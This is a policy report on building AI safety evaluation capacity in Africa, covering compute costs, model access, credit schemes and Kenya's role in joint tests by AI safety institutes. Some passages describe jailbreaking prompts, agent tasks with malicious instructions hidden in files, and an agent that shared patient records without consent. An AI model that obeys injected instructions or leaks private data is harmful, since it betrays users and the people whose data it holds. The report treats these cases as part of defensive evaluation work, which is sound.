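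A wrong choice about which risks count is also harder to correct in law than in equipment or staff. The same GPUs can run audits of loan scores or evaluations of frontier models, and a statistician who has done the audits can learn to analyse the evaluations. But if parliament gives a regulator powers only over consumer harm, the regulator cannot make a developer hand over its tests of whether a model can help build weapons. An institute with a mandate only for frontier models may have no right to see a lender's records of refused loans. A region can therefore start training people before it agrees on a list of risks, but it should settle the list before it drafts the law.

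## How much computing power and model access safety work needs

A typical research project on large AI models takes about four people, four GPUs and four months. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,889 papers on general-purpose models that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. The median paper used four GPUs. The study also surveyed 229 first authors, whose projects had a median of four active contributors and lasted a median of 123 days.

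The median of four GPUs is probably too low. Only about one paper in six reported how many GPUs it used. When Hao and colleagues compared 140 papers with their authors' answers, 46% of these authors had used more GPUs than they reported, sometimes for experiments they left out of the paper. The median also covers only papers that conferences accepted, so it leaves out projects that failed because researchers lacked hardware.

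The cost of four GPUs depends on where the researcher rents them. Companies supplying India's national pool offered an average price of about $1.30 per GPU-hour. Tsado and Lee's figures for African data scientists, $1,000 a month for about two hours a day on an A100, work out to nearly $17 per GPU-hour. Running four GPUs continuously for 123 days uses about 11,800 GPU-hours, which would cost $15,000 at the Indian price and almost $200,000 at the African one. By comparison, paying four people the Cape Town fellowship's stipend of $3,000 a month would cost $48,000 over four months.

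On these rough figures, GPUs cost a project more than people do once the rental price passes about $4 per GPU per hour. The real threshold could be quite a bit higher or lower, because few projects use their GPUs all day or have contributors working full time. Still, those who would buy computing power first and those who would train people first disagree partly because they have different rental prices in mind.

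### Costs by kind of work

Many safety projects need much less than four GPUs. The table gives only computing costs. Where a GPU is needed, the lower figure uses the Indian price and the higher one uses the African price. An open model is one whose parameters ("weights") anyone can download.

| Kind of work | Hardware | Model access | Computing cost of one study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy research | Laptop | None | Close to nothing |
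| Benchmark design | Laptop, or a desktop computer with one GPU | API or open model for trial runs | Up to about $1,500 for a graphics card |
| API testing | Laptop | API | $1,200–$4,600 for 150,000 replies |
| Interpretability on a small open model | One GPU | Open weights | $900–$12,000 for a month of continuous use |
| Fine-tuning a small open model | One data-centre GPU | Open weights | $150–$1,900 |
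| Long agent evaluation | Laptop, plus ordinary servers for the agent's tools | API | $5,000–$20,000 for 500 runs |

Policy research takes little more than working time. Besides the Kenyan critique of HealthBench, Adan and colleagues describe a 2025 review led from the African Leadership University in Rwanda. The review drew on published studies to plan how African universities should govern AI, and it required no model or GPU.

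Benchmark design, too, mainly takes people's time. Mabokela, Primus and Celik (2025) describe in *Advancing sentiment analysis for low-resourced African languages using pre-trained language models* how they recruited three native speakers for each of five languages to build SAfriSenti, the collection of Southern African tweets. The speakers worked through batches of 1,000 tweets without pay from March to June 2022. A benchmark's design also affects how much others must spend to run it. AfroBench, which combines 22 datasets in 64 African languages, has a smaller version for groups with less money.

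Interpretability researchers need enough GPU memory to hold the whole model. In the usual format each parameter takes two bytes, so a model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 gigabytes and fits on a good consumer card with 24 gigabytes. A model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 gigabytes, or two data-centre GPUs of 80 gigabytes each. Llama 3.1 405B, which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested in the international network's first joint exercise, takes 810 gigabytes and needs more than ten such GPUs, before counting any working space. Researchers can compress a model to make it fit, but compression may change the behaviour they want to study.

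Published costs for interpretability work are scarce. In 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech and Google examined the internals of medical language models for cultural bias, using knowledge of herbal remedies from ten African countries. According to Adan and colleagues, the researchers did not say what computers they used. The figure in the table is therefore only the price of renting one GPU for a month.

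### The machines behind four African studies

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?* (Akera, Nafula and colleagues, 2025) gives a well-documented example from Sunbird AI, a Ugandan team. The team fine-tuned eight versions of Whisper, an open speech-recognition model from OpenAI with 1.55 billion parameters, on between one hour and 1,400 hours of recorded Kinyarwanda. They measured each version's word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. The rate was 44% without fine-tuning, 12.5% with 50 hours of recordings and 7.1% with the full set.

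Training the eight versions took about 86 hours, and testing them and the original model took another 27. If each run used a single H100 or A100, the total is about 113 GPU-hours, not counting a separate model for Kikuyu. Adan and colleagues put the study at about 20 GPU-hours, which is about what the longest run alone used. The difference costs little at Indian prices, but it matters to anyone budgeting from one successful run. The version trained on a single hour of speech used nearly four hours of GPU time and made more mistakes than the original model.

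Building a language model from scratch takes far more computing power. The South African company Lelapa AI trained InkubaLM, a model with 0.4 billion parameters for five African languages, on eight A100s for 16 days. That is 3,072 GPU-hours, which would cost between $4,000 and $51,000 at the two prices. In *InkubaLM*, Tonja, Dossou and colleagues (2024) thank Microsoft for computing credits but say the training ran on Google's cloud in South-East Asia. Whichever company paid, the team trained the model on machines it did not own, on another continent.

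Mabokela and colleagues used much less computing power. They fine-tuned most of their models on Colab Pro+, the paid version of Google's online service, and rented servers from Amazon. When Colab couldn't handle the larger models, they used one computer with an Intel i9 processor, 32 gigabytes of memory and an NVIDIA GeForce graphics card, the kind of machine people buy for video games. According to Adan and colleagues, the ultrasound study *Generalisability of fetal ultrasound deep learning models to low-resource imaging settings* (Sendra-Balcells, Campello and colleagues, 2023) also needed only one consumer graphics card.

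### How universities elsewhere manage

These teams were not unusually short of hardware by academic standards. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that in a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers, a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Lelapa had eight A100s, twice the typical number. But the comparison makes access in Africa look better than it is, because it includes only African teams that found the machines they needed. Hardly any of the data scientists in Tsado and Lee's sample had a GPU on site.

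Researchers with few GPUs can sometimes make up for the shortage by training for longer. The developers of Pythia-1B, an open model, trained it on 64 GPUs in three days. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) found that four GPUs could reproduce it in 18 days with more efficient settings, cutting the total from 192 GPU-days to 72. An 18-day wait is tolerable for a thesis but too long for a government that must decide next week whether to buy a system.

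The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, lets researchers with approved projects use its cluster with no limit on GPUs or GPU-hours, although trainees usually get only part of the cluster. Access lasts for one or two periods of about four months, after which researchers must report their progress and may apply again.

Several rules restrict this offer. Jobs stop after 48 hours unless staff approve a longer run, and the scheduling software gives jobs that need many GPUs lower priority. Sunbird's longest run would fit within the time limit, but Lelapa's 16 days of training would need special permission or eight separate jobs. CAIS accepts only research on machine-learning safety and particularly wants work on transparency and resistance to attacks. It considers other subjects if applicants can justify them, so an auditor studying refused loans in Nairobi would first have to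 persuade CAIS that the work counts as safety research.

### The bill for a test in ten languages

Most funded groups can afford API testing. Suppose a team writes 1,000 prompts, translates them into ten languages, and sends each one to five models three times, because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. The team would collect 1,000 × 10 × 5 × 3 = 150,000 replies.

Providers charge by the token, which is a whole word or a few letters. If the average reply has 500 tokens, the models will write 75 million tokens. Prices vary more than tenfold between models and change often, so we assume an average of $10 per million tokens written and $2 per million tokens read. We also assume that each prompt is 100 tokens long and that another model scores every reply. To do so, it reads the prompt, the reply and 400 tokens of instructions, then writes a 50-token verdict.

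| Item | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 75 million written | $750 |
| Prompts | 15 million read | $30 |
| Automatic scoring | 150 million read, 7.5 million written | $375 |
| *Basic bill* | | *$1,155* |
| Extra tokens, if five of the languages need twice as many | 37.5 million written, 52.5 million read | $480 |
| Intermediate reasoning, at 2,000 tokens per reply | 300 million written | $3,000 |
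| *Full bill* | | *$4,635* |

The bill includes extra tokens for some languages because the same sentence can take more tokens in one language than in another. The software that divides text into tokens learns common letter sequences from a sample of writing, which for most commercial models is largely English. It may keep an English word whole but split a Yoruba word with tone marks into several pieces, and the customer pays for each piece. Lelapa avoided some of this splitting by building its own set of 61,788 tokens for InkubaLM from the languages the model would use. Customers of a commercial API have to use the provider's tokens. The doubling assumed in the table could be too high for Swahili and too low for a language with its own script.

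Capping every reply at 500 tokens to save money can make languages look more different in safety than they are. The cap might allow a complete answer in English but cut off the Yoruba answer halfway, perhaps just before a warning or a dangerous instruction.

Adan and colleagues cite research showing that speakers of languages with little digital text pay more for each unit of useful output, and that changes in exchange rates make bills in dollars harder to predict. But in this example, the extra tokens affect the bill less than the choice of model does. Many recent models write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, and providers generally charge for it. Models two and a half times as expensive as the assumed average would bring the full bill to about $11,600.

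Human checking could easily cost as much as the models. If native speakers review one in ten of 150,000 replies and spend two minutes on each, the work takes 500 hours. At about $7 an hour, the equivalent of AISAR's stipend in Buenos Aires, that costs about $3,500. For comparison, the international network's second joint exercise used just over 6,000 translated prompts and two models, which would give a little over 12,000 replies if the testers ran each prompt once on each model.

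### Why agents cost more

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Before each step, the model usually reads the record of all earlier steps, so the computation needed rises roughly with the square of the number of steps. If each step adds *k* tokens to the record, the model reads about *k* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens over a run of *n* steps.

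At 1,000 tokens per step, an agent reads about 5 million tokens over a run of 100 steps, which costs $10 at the price assumed above. Fifty tasks with ten attempts each would cost around $5,000 for one model. Doubling the runs to 200 steps would quadruple the cost to $20,000. Some providers charge less for text the model has just read, and many agents summarise old steps to save space, so bills may be much lower. But an evaluator who switches from single questions to long tasks should expect to test fewer models with the same money.

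SPAR's limit of $30,000 per project would pay to run one model through the longer version of this test, with some money left for mistakes. The network's July 2025 exercise on agents would be a better guide to real costs, but Adan and colleagues' account of it doesn't include a budget.

### Access that money doesn't buy

API access shows only a model's inputs and outputs, which rules out several kinds of safety work on the leading commercial models. An interpretability researcher can't check whether a model that outputs "I don't know" internally represents the answer. A red-teamer can't use the model's parameters to calculate which string of text would break its safeguards. Outsiders usually can't find out how much retraining would remove those safeguards unless the provider sells fine-tuning and allows the experiment.

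None of the African benchmarking projects that Adan and colleagues studied documents access to a proprietary model's internals. A developer can also sell a model that refuses dangerous requests and keep the unrestricted version for a few testers it has chosen. An evaluator with an ordinary account could then measure how often the model refuses, but not what it could do for someone who got past the refusals. If a company withdraws a model altogether, as France told the Geneva meeting some had done, outsiders cannot test it.

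Structured access is a compromise between offering an ordinary API and handing over the model. The developer keeps the parameters on its own machines and lets approved researchers do particular things, such as read internal signals or test a version without safeguards. This protects the model from theft, but the developer decides who gets access and which experiments are possible. A region therefore needs someone to negotiate with the developer, and a public institute would probably do that better than a graduate student.

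AEF-1, a standard that the AI Evaluator Forum updated in December 2025, offers a starting point for such negotiations. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, independent evaluators need at least to be free to ask the model whatever they like, and ideally to have access to its internals. They also need enough computing power to repeat and refine their tests, enough time, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of results. None of the eight evaluations with an African evaluator documents all the minimum conditions, though Adan and colleagues add that few academic evaluations anywhere would.

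Evaluators can lose even ordinary access to a model. Trying to make it produce harmful text may break the terms of service, and the provider can close the account or threaten legal action. Some researchers have called for a "safe harbour", a promise by companies not to punish good-faith testing. This protection matters more to a team with one account and no lawyer than to a large institute.

### Free credits and who can get them

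Several companies give researchers free use of their models or cloud computing services. For the company schemes it lists, the table gives the terms Adan and colleagues found in December 2025.

| Scheme | Who uses it | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Teams behind Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench | One project; OpenAI decides on renewal |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Uhura team | One project; must reapply |
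| Google research credits and academic programme for its open Gemma models | AfroBench and IrokoBench teams | Credits expire each cycle |
| Microsoft Azure credits | Lelapa AI | Length of the agreement |
| Amazon Web Services research credits | None of the twelve African projects | 12 months |
| Oracle for Research | IrokoBench team | One project |
| CAIS cluster | Approved safety projects; the rules name no eligible countries | About four or eight months |
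| ACCESS and NAIRR, public schemes in the United States | American researchers and educators | Varies with the allocation |

Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench all came from Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages, so working in Africa evidently doesn't disqualify a team from the commercial schemes. But connections may help, since several of Uhura's co-authors worked for OpenAI, which supplied free credits for the tests. An unknown group in Lomé might have a harder time getting accepted, and the published terms don't show how many applicants companies turn away or where those applicants live.

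Applying also takes time that a small team could spend on research. The IrokoBench team relied on five short-term sources of support, including the Lacuna Fund, which supports datasets, and a grant from Cohere For AI, the research laboratory of the company Cohere. Allen and Taufer describe the same burden in the United States, where researchers without administrative staff must prepare budgets, computing plans and reports themselves.

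The two American public schemes are worth copying in how they let newcomers start. ACCESS offers small, quickly approved allocations for a first project, without a long proposal, and larger ones after competitive review. It has served more than 2,000 institutions. Even so, researchers at the country's most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of the users of these national computing resources from 2014 to 2023 and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Use of the new cluster in Cape Town could become similarly concentrated among its best-equipped users unless its operators reserve time for others.

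Cassava, which runs more than 2,000 GPUs in Cape Town, had no documented access programme for AI researchers when Adan and colleagues checked. A regulator or university that wants GPU time nearby could ask for such a programme as a condition of a public contract. A few GPUs reserved for safety work would be enough each month for several studies the size of Sunbird's.

### Whether results from open models carry over

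Open models remove most of the access problem, since researchers can examine their internals, retrain them and keep the same version for years. They are already the most common choice in research. Hao and colleagues found that Meta's Llama models appeared in more papers than any others. Safety institutes also use open models, and their network's second joint exercise compared two of them, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B.

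Critics reply that such work may reveal little about the strongest commercial models. Researchers can't use a small model to study how a more capable one would behave on long tasks that only the more capable one can complete. A small model may also lack the basic language skills a study needs. On AfriXNLI, a test in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, InkubaLM averaged 33.5 across five African languages. On AfriMMLU, which has four possible answers to each question, it averaged 26.2. Both scores are close to what guessing would produce. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters did only slightly better, at 37.7 and 28.1.

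These models date from 2024, and newer small models may understand the languages better. But the scores suggest that safety tests on small models can mislead. If a model doesn't understand a harmful request in isiXhosa, it can't give a useful answer, so an evaluator who counts dangerous replies will record it as safe. A larger model that understands the request could be much more dangerous. A team should therefore check that a small model can handle harmless questions in a language before testing its safety in that language.

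Results don't always carry over between models of similar age, either. In the second joint exercise, the two models' results in Kiswahili differed by as much as 31 percentage points.

Methods developed on small models are more likely to carry over to frontier models than measurements made on small models. For example, a team can develop a technique for finding deceptive answers on a model with 8 billion parameters, and a researcher with better access can then try it on a frontier model. Even if the technique fails there, the team's published code saves the researcher some work. A failure rate measured on the small model is evidence only about that model and perhaps its close relatives. A team can make a stronger case that a result applies to larger models by repeating the experiment on several sizes from the same family. An effect that grows from 1 to 8 to 70 billion parameters is more likely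 to persist in still larger models than one that appears at a single size. The 70-billion-parameter model needs only two data-centre GPUs.

The objection is also weaker for a region worried about systems already in use. If a lender in Nairobi or a clinic in Kampala runs an open model because it is cheap, that is the model that can harm people, and researchers can test it directly. The objection is much stronger for someone who wants to know whether next year's frontier model will help build a weapon, because that work requires access to the frontier model itself.

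### If AI agents do the research

Some expect computing power to matter more than trained people once AI systems can do much of the research. Agents can already write code, run experiments and summarise the results, and developers have begun to use them on alignment problems. If an agent could do most of a junior researcher's work, a laboratory with 10,000 GPUs could run thousands of agents at once, and a region that had spent its money on fellowships would fall further behind.

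The Cape Town fellowship budgeted $20,500 per fellow, of which only about $400 was for compute. If agents let each fellow run ten times as many experiments, compute would cost $4,000, or about a sixth of the new total. It would exceed all other costs combined only if each fellow ran about 50 times as many experiments. This rough estimate excludes the price of using the agents, which could be considerable, so the real threshold is lower.

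More experiments are useful only if someone can tell which results to believe. Hao and colleagues ran into a small version of this problem when they used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to collect GPU numbers from papers. In a sample of 312 papers, human readers found the number in 172 and the model found it in 116. A current model would presumably miss fewer. But when the researchers asked the people who had written the papers, they got a number for 288, so more than a hundred papers didn't include it in the text, and more computing power would not have helped to find it.

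Akera and colleagues ran into the same limit in speech recognition. They wrote simple automatic rules to explain the 2,187 worst transcriptions from their Kikuyu model. The rules attributed 39% to noisy or unclear reference transcripts and left 48% as "other/unclear". Better software could sort more of the remainder, but eventually a Kikuyu speaker has to listen to the recordings.

Automation is therefore likely to favour laboratories with a lot of computing power in work that a machine can check, such as finding a prompt that makes a model fail. People should remain the bottleneck for longer in work that depends on local knowledge or judgements about what counts as harm. A region that uses AI agents for the first kind of work will also depend on the companies that supply them, which may be the same companies whose models it wants to test.

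## Whether contributing to joint tests brings control over them

Joint tests let a country with little computing power take part in evaluating AI models, because one institute runs the models while the others supply questions, translate them and check the replies. But the contributors may have little say over what the test covers, how the organisers score it or whether anyone repeats it.

### Four questions about control

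Adan and colleagues developed a framework called PAAI to tell these situations apart. The letters stand for power, access, adequacy and independence, and each comes with a question:

1. *Power:* who decides what to test and how, and who controls the resources?
2. *Access:* on what terms can the evaluator use those resources, and for how long?
3. *Adequacy:* are the resources good enough for the purpose, and does the test fit the place where people will use the model?
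4. *Independence:* can the evaluator choose a target, run the test, publish the results and keep going without anyone else's approval?

The framework divides power into two kinds. Design authority is the power to decide what an evaluation tests and how to score it. A team with full design authority might, for example, define harm and write the scoring instructions, while a team with a smaller share supplies tasks or languages under another team's rules. Infrastructure authority is control over the compute, data, funding and model access that the evaluation runs on. The framework distinguishes four configurations by who holds each kind.

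| Configuration | Design authority | Infrastructure authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Others, or shared with them | Others | African hospitals in the Barcelona ultrasound study |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Others, or none used | AfroBench |
| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, at least in part | Lelapa AI |
| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator | The EU's AI Office in the July 2025 joint test |

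These cases call for different remedies. Lelapa would benefit from more computing power and money. AfroBench's designers need access that a company can't withdraw. Free GPU time alone would do little for the hospitals in the ultrasound study.

"Extractive" is a harsh word for some of the cases it covers, which include both hospitals that sent scans to Spain and Kenyan testers who wrote their own tasks and are co-authors of the report. Adan and colleagues record authorship separately because an author's credit doesn't give anyone the means to run a test.

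### Twelve African projects

To apply the framework, Adan and colleagues found more than 200 sources by searching academic databases, policy reports and code repositories. They examined 47 in detail and kept the twelve projects mentioned earlier. Each project evaluated something identifiable, concerned Africa and had enough public documentation to answer at least two of the four questions. Three researchers used a shared codebook to code every project separately, then discussed their disagreements until they reached consensus. They give no statistics on how often they disagreed.

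| Project | Design authority | Infrastructure authority | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second joint test (Kenya's part) | External | External | None |
| Georgia Tech study of medical models | External | External | Not assessed |
| Barcelona ultrasound study | External | External | Not assessed |
| Third joint test (Kenya's part) | Partial | External | Minimal |
| Uhura | African | External | Partial |
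| AfroBench | African | External | Partial |
| IrokoBench | African | External | Partial |
| HealthBench critique | African | None used | For the critique only |
| Rwandan higher-education review | African | None used | For the analysis only |
| Lelapa's InkubaLM | African | Partial | Partial |
| Sunbird's speech study | African | African | High |
| SAfriSenti | African | African | High |

No project with design authority alone had more than partial independence. The two highly rated projects, Sunbird's study and SAfriSenti, had both kinds of authority.

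The definitions make any other result unlikely. In the codebook, a team is partially independent if it controls design and publication but relies on infrastructure that someone could withdraw. It is highly independent if it also controls execution. A team without authority over its infrastructure could therefore hardly have been rated more than partially independent. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the link is partly built into their definitions, and that the cases are too few for the pattern to count as a statistical result.

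Sunbird's rating also depends on a coding rule that counts a foundation grant as the evaluator's own resource, because the funder can't withdraw it at will during the funded period. Credits from a cloud company count as partly or wholly external. If the rule treated Sunbird's grant like Lelapa's Microsoft credits, SAfriSenti would be the only project with both kinds of authority. The rule is reasonable for a single study but less so over longer periods, because grants also run out.

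The table is more useful for describing these projects than for testing a theory. African teams led the design of eight of the twelve projects but fully controlled the infrastructure of only two. Among these projects, people who could design an evaluation were less scarce than resources a team could rely on. That may not hold for the region as a whole, because the sample excludes groups that never got an evaluation started.

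### Three joint tests

Two of the twelve cases are Kenya's roles in joint tests by the international network of AI safety institutes. Adan and colleagues therefore also coded the role of every member in all three tests the network has published, to see whether the same division of work appears among rich countries.

| Published | What the members tested | Leaders | Who ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
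| November 2024 | One open model on mathematics, reading and multilingual questions | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | The same three |
| February 2025 | Two open models' safeguards in ten languages; one model's hacking skills | Singapore and Japan (languages), United Kingdom (hacking) | Singapore and the United Kingdom; Japan and Australia repeated one language each |
| July 2025 | AI agents' handling of fraud and private data in nine languages; hacking skills | Singapore (fraud and data), United Kingdom (hacking) | Singapore and the United Kingdom; Australia and the EU's AI Office (hacking); France and South Korea (variations) |

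The 2024 pilot shows why it matters who runs the models. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), three institutes gave Llama 3.1 405B the same school mathematics problems. The model first scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in the United Kingdom's and 96.4% in the United States'. The teams exchanged code and output records and found they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and used different software to read its answers. After corrections, the model's score in Singapore's test rose to 96.2%.

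Singapore found the problem because two other institutes had run the same test. A contributor who receives only the leader's results has nothing to compare them with. Prompt choices also changed the scores. On a reading test, the American institute spent extra time refining its prompts and got 82.7, while the British institute used basic prompts and got 73.3.

The American institute alone ran the pilot's multilingual questions, in fourteen languages. The model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili, but the testers had given it worked examples of reasoning only in English. Members later concluded that working with native speakers might make such tests more balanced. The seven members that didn't lead the pilot contributed "input", but the report doesn't say what each one did.

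The language half of the second test followed that suggestion. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 699 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Members translated all or part of the set into nine languages. Singapore ran the models on Moonshot and used a third model to score the replies. Each institute then had people check the replies in one to three languages.

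The United Kingdom ran the hacking part of the joint test. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports 130,000 model runs on prompts from a French benchmark and 800 on Cybench, a set of professional hacking exercises. Japan and South Korea supplied translations, and several members studied the records of the model's actions.

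The third test moved from chat to agents. In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain that each agent received 156 tasks per language and a choice of simulated tools. If the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake identity, the agent passed only by refusing outright. If a harmless task led the agent to a file with a malicious instruction hidden in it, the agent had to ignore that instruction, and refusing the whole task counted as a failure.

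The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) stresses that its office was one of three members that ran the evaluations in the hacking half of the third test. The office helped run these evaluations without having designed any part of them. The United States took no part in the third test, but the other members used a version of Cybench that its institute had built. A member can therefore influence a test by supplying the software, even if it doesn't take part.

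### From checking Kiswahili to writing fraud tasks

Kenya has no recorded role in the pilot. In the second test, its staff checked the models' Kiswahili replies and wrote the section on that language. In the third, they did the same work and also translated tasks, analysed records of the hacking runs, and wrote ten new tasks about phishing, impersonation and other fraud, along with the simulated tools for them.

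According to Adan and colleagues, Kenya and France were the only members besides the leaders to contribute new tasks to the third test. France's 13 tasks came from AgentDojo, an existing public benchmark, so the Kenyan tasks may have been the only ones written from scratch. The Kenyan tasks made up about 6% of the tasks in each language. Because members translated the whole set, agents working in French and Japanese were also tested on fraud scenarios that Kenyans had written.

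Kenya helped design the tests, but there is no record that it ran a model in any of them or had any control over the infrastructure. Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring system.

By annotating replies, the Kenyan staff decided which Kiswahili runs passed, because the official pass rates came from human verdicts rather than the automated scorer. They reported, for example, that the stronger agent had shared patient records for "research purposes" without checking who wanted them or whether the patients had consented. They asked for models that better reflect regional expectations about privacy.

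No single participant could change the rule they were applying. Participants disagreed, for instance, about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without first removing the patient's name, and any answer would have to apply to every language in the test. A country that wants to measure an agent's behaviour against its own privacy law needs a test it can design and run itself.

Contributors did get some of the rules changed. Discussions during the second test led to a new label for replies that fitted no category. In the third, the organisers responded to feedback from the previous round by keeping the automated verdicts off the main annotation sheet, so that they wouldn't influence human annotators. Australia and France also proposed extra measures.

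Canada's experience shows that contributing to a joint test brings only limited control over it. Its testers found that one prompt in the second test treated *The Waste Land*, T. S. Eliot's 1922 poem, as protected by copyright. Its copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping someone copy the poem there would not have been wrong. The Canadians strongly advised the organisers to take regional context into account next time. Seah and colleagues report that translators adapted some of the tasks in the third test to local culture, but not all.

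### Canada, Japan and Australia

Canada is the only other member without a recorded model run in any of the tests. It translated and checked Cantonese and Farsi in the second test, worked on Farsi again in the third and helped analyse the hacking runs. Since Canada is rich, national income can't fully explain who runs models. The documents don't show whether either country chose its role, and some runs may have gone unreported.

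Japan's record is a further reason for caution. It co-led the second test and ran its own Japanese version, but has no recorded runs in the third. Its staff may have had other work, or the members may have agreed to divide the tasks differently, but Japan clearly hadn't lost the ability to run a model in five months. It is also unclear who led the third test. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists Japan as a leader, while Seah and colleagues name only Singapore and the United Kingdom.

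Canada and Japan can probably run a model outside the network whenever they need to, so their role in a joint test is weak evidence of how independent they are. For Kenya, whose planned institute still had no public budget in September 2026, a joint test may be one of the few chances to learn how to run such an evaluation.

Australia's role differed from Kenya's and Canada's, and it led no part of the tests. In the second test, it ran the Mandarin prompts itself, with the same settings but on a slightly different computing set-up, so that the group could see whether the set-up affected the results. In the third, it ran hacking evaluations. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) says Australia drew on researchers at Data61, the digital research arm of the national science agency.

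### Where the automated scorers failed

In the third test, two language models read the record of each run and judged whether the agent had passed. Seah and colleagues compared their verdicts with those of human annotators. Across all languages, the larger scorer disagreed with the human on 15% to 36% of the runs that the human could judge, and the smaller one on 23% to 41%. This discrepancy rate was usually highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

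Kenya's section of the report gives slightly higher disagreement rates for Kiswahili than those ranges allow, 37.7% for the larger scorer and 41.6% for the smaller. Human annotators passed only about 35% of the Kiswahili runs, so a program that automatically failed every run would have disagreed with them about 35% of the time, roughly as often as the larger scorer and less often than the smaller one. In Hindi, the smaller scorer, whose developer claims support only for English, disagreed with humans on 44% of fraud tasks and 52% of tasks about private data, about as often as a coin toss would.

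The errors mostly made the agents look safer than they were. When a user asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal account, the human annotators recognised the request as malicious, but the scorers treated it as harmless. Scorers also passed some agents that began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. In Mandarin, however, both scorers were stricter than the annotators.

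Language was only one of the causes. On Kiswahili fraud tasks, the larger scorer disagreed with humans on 19.5% of the stronger agent's runs but 40.3% of the weaker agent's. The weaker agent often switched to English or asked for more information instead of clearly accepting or refusing, which made its runs hard to judge. Many tasks also failed for technical reasons, such as a missing file. A better scorer, clearer tasks and working tools would all help.

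Adan and colleagues point out that the scorers performed worst in the languages of participants with the least control over the infrastructure. This fits all three languages in the third test, since India is not a member. But the order was different in the second test, where Vij and colleagues report that the discrepancy was highest for Japanese, at 18.9%, even though Japan had co-led the language tests and run its own version. Telugu followed at 15.0%, and Kiswahili was among the four languages at 5% or less.

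The figures from the two tests aren't directly comparable, because the tests used different scorers and judging a chat reply is easier than judging a long series of actions. Even so, the Japanese result makes it unlikely that being one of the leaders is enough to get a reliable scorer. In both tests, fluent speakers checked the verdicts, and without them nobody would have known that the scorer was wrong. An evaluator who wants to test an agent in Kiswahili still needs such speakers, which gives the countries that employ them some bargaining power.

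### A ladder or a ceiling

A more hopeful reading of the same records is that countries learn by taking on a little more each time. Kenya went from checking replies to writing tasks in five months. France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office had no recorded model runs in the second test but ran models in the third. On this view, Kenya's part in the design was a normal step towards running its own evaluation, which it could not reasonably have been expected to do by July 2025.

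The evidence for such a progression is weaker than it looks. Those three members are rich and probably had suitable staff and machines before they joined, so their new role doesn't show that the earlier test taught them to run models. Kenya's progress is better evidence of learning, but only of learning to write test tasks. A person can write good fraud tasks for years without learning to set up a model, find a fault in the scoring software or estimate the cost of a run.

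Letting one institute run the whole test also has advantages. The pilot showed that small differences in set-up can change a score by several points. After the second test, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes reported that using the same prompts and software from the start had saved time and made the results easier to compare. If all ten members had run the models separately, they might have spent most of their time working out why their results differed.

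Singapore ran the joint test in every language, and Australia and Japan each repeated it in one. This kept the main results comparable and gave Australia and Japan more than a supporting role, since they practised running the test and could check Singapore's work. Kenya could do the same by repeating the test in Kiswahili.

Adan and colleagues turn their framework into conditions that anyone can check against a published report. The table compares these conditions with Kenya's position in the third test and lists the evidence that would show a real change.

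| Condition for each participant | Kenya in July 2025 | What a later test would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Leads at least one type of harm or task, including its scoring | Partly met: wrote tasks, but did not set the scoring | Kenya writes the pass and fail rules for fraud |
| Receives models and compute directly | Not met | Kenya runs at least its own tasks |
| Has written access terms lasting several years | Not documented | The network publishes the terms |
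| Gets tasks that fit local risks and automated scorers checked in its language | Partly met | Organisers measure the scorer's Kiswahili errors before relying on it |
| May publish separately and keep using the data and tools | Partly met: co-authorship, but no documented right to rerun the test | Kenyan staff publish new results of their own |

The second and last conditions would best show whether contributing to joint tests leads to control over them. If Kenya ran its own tasks in the next test and published a follow-up, that would suggest it does. If Kenya wrote 50 tasks instead of ten and Singapore ran them all, Kenya would have more work but hardly more control. It would also help to know whether Kenya had asked to run models, and Adan and colleagues plan interviews that might answer this.

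The next joint test may be a long way off. None appears to have been published between July 2025 and early October 2026. The main joint product since July 2025 of the network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, is the guidance it completed in Seoul, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). AISI says that the guidance covers how to choose a benchmark, set up the model, score the replies and track down faults, and that members plan more guidance, with particular attention to agents.

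A country can also shape the rules of evaluation by writing guidance, which does not require it to run models. Canada's institute, for example, wrote a paper on what evaluators should disclose, one of three that AISI highlighted alongside the document. Singapore and France wrote the others. However, a newcomer gets fewer chances to practise when a network writes guidance instead of running tests.

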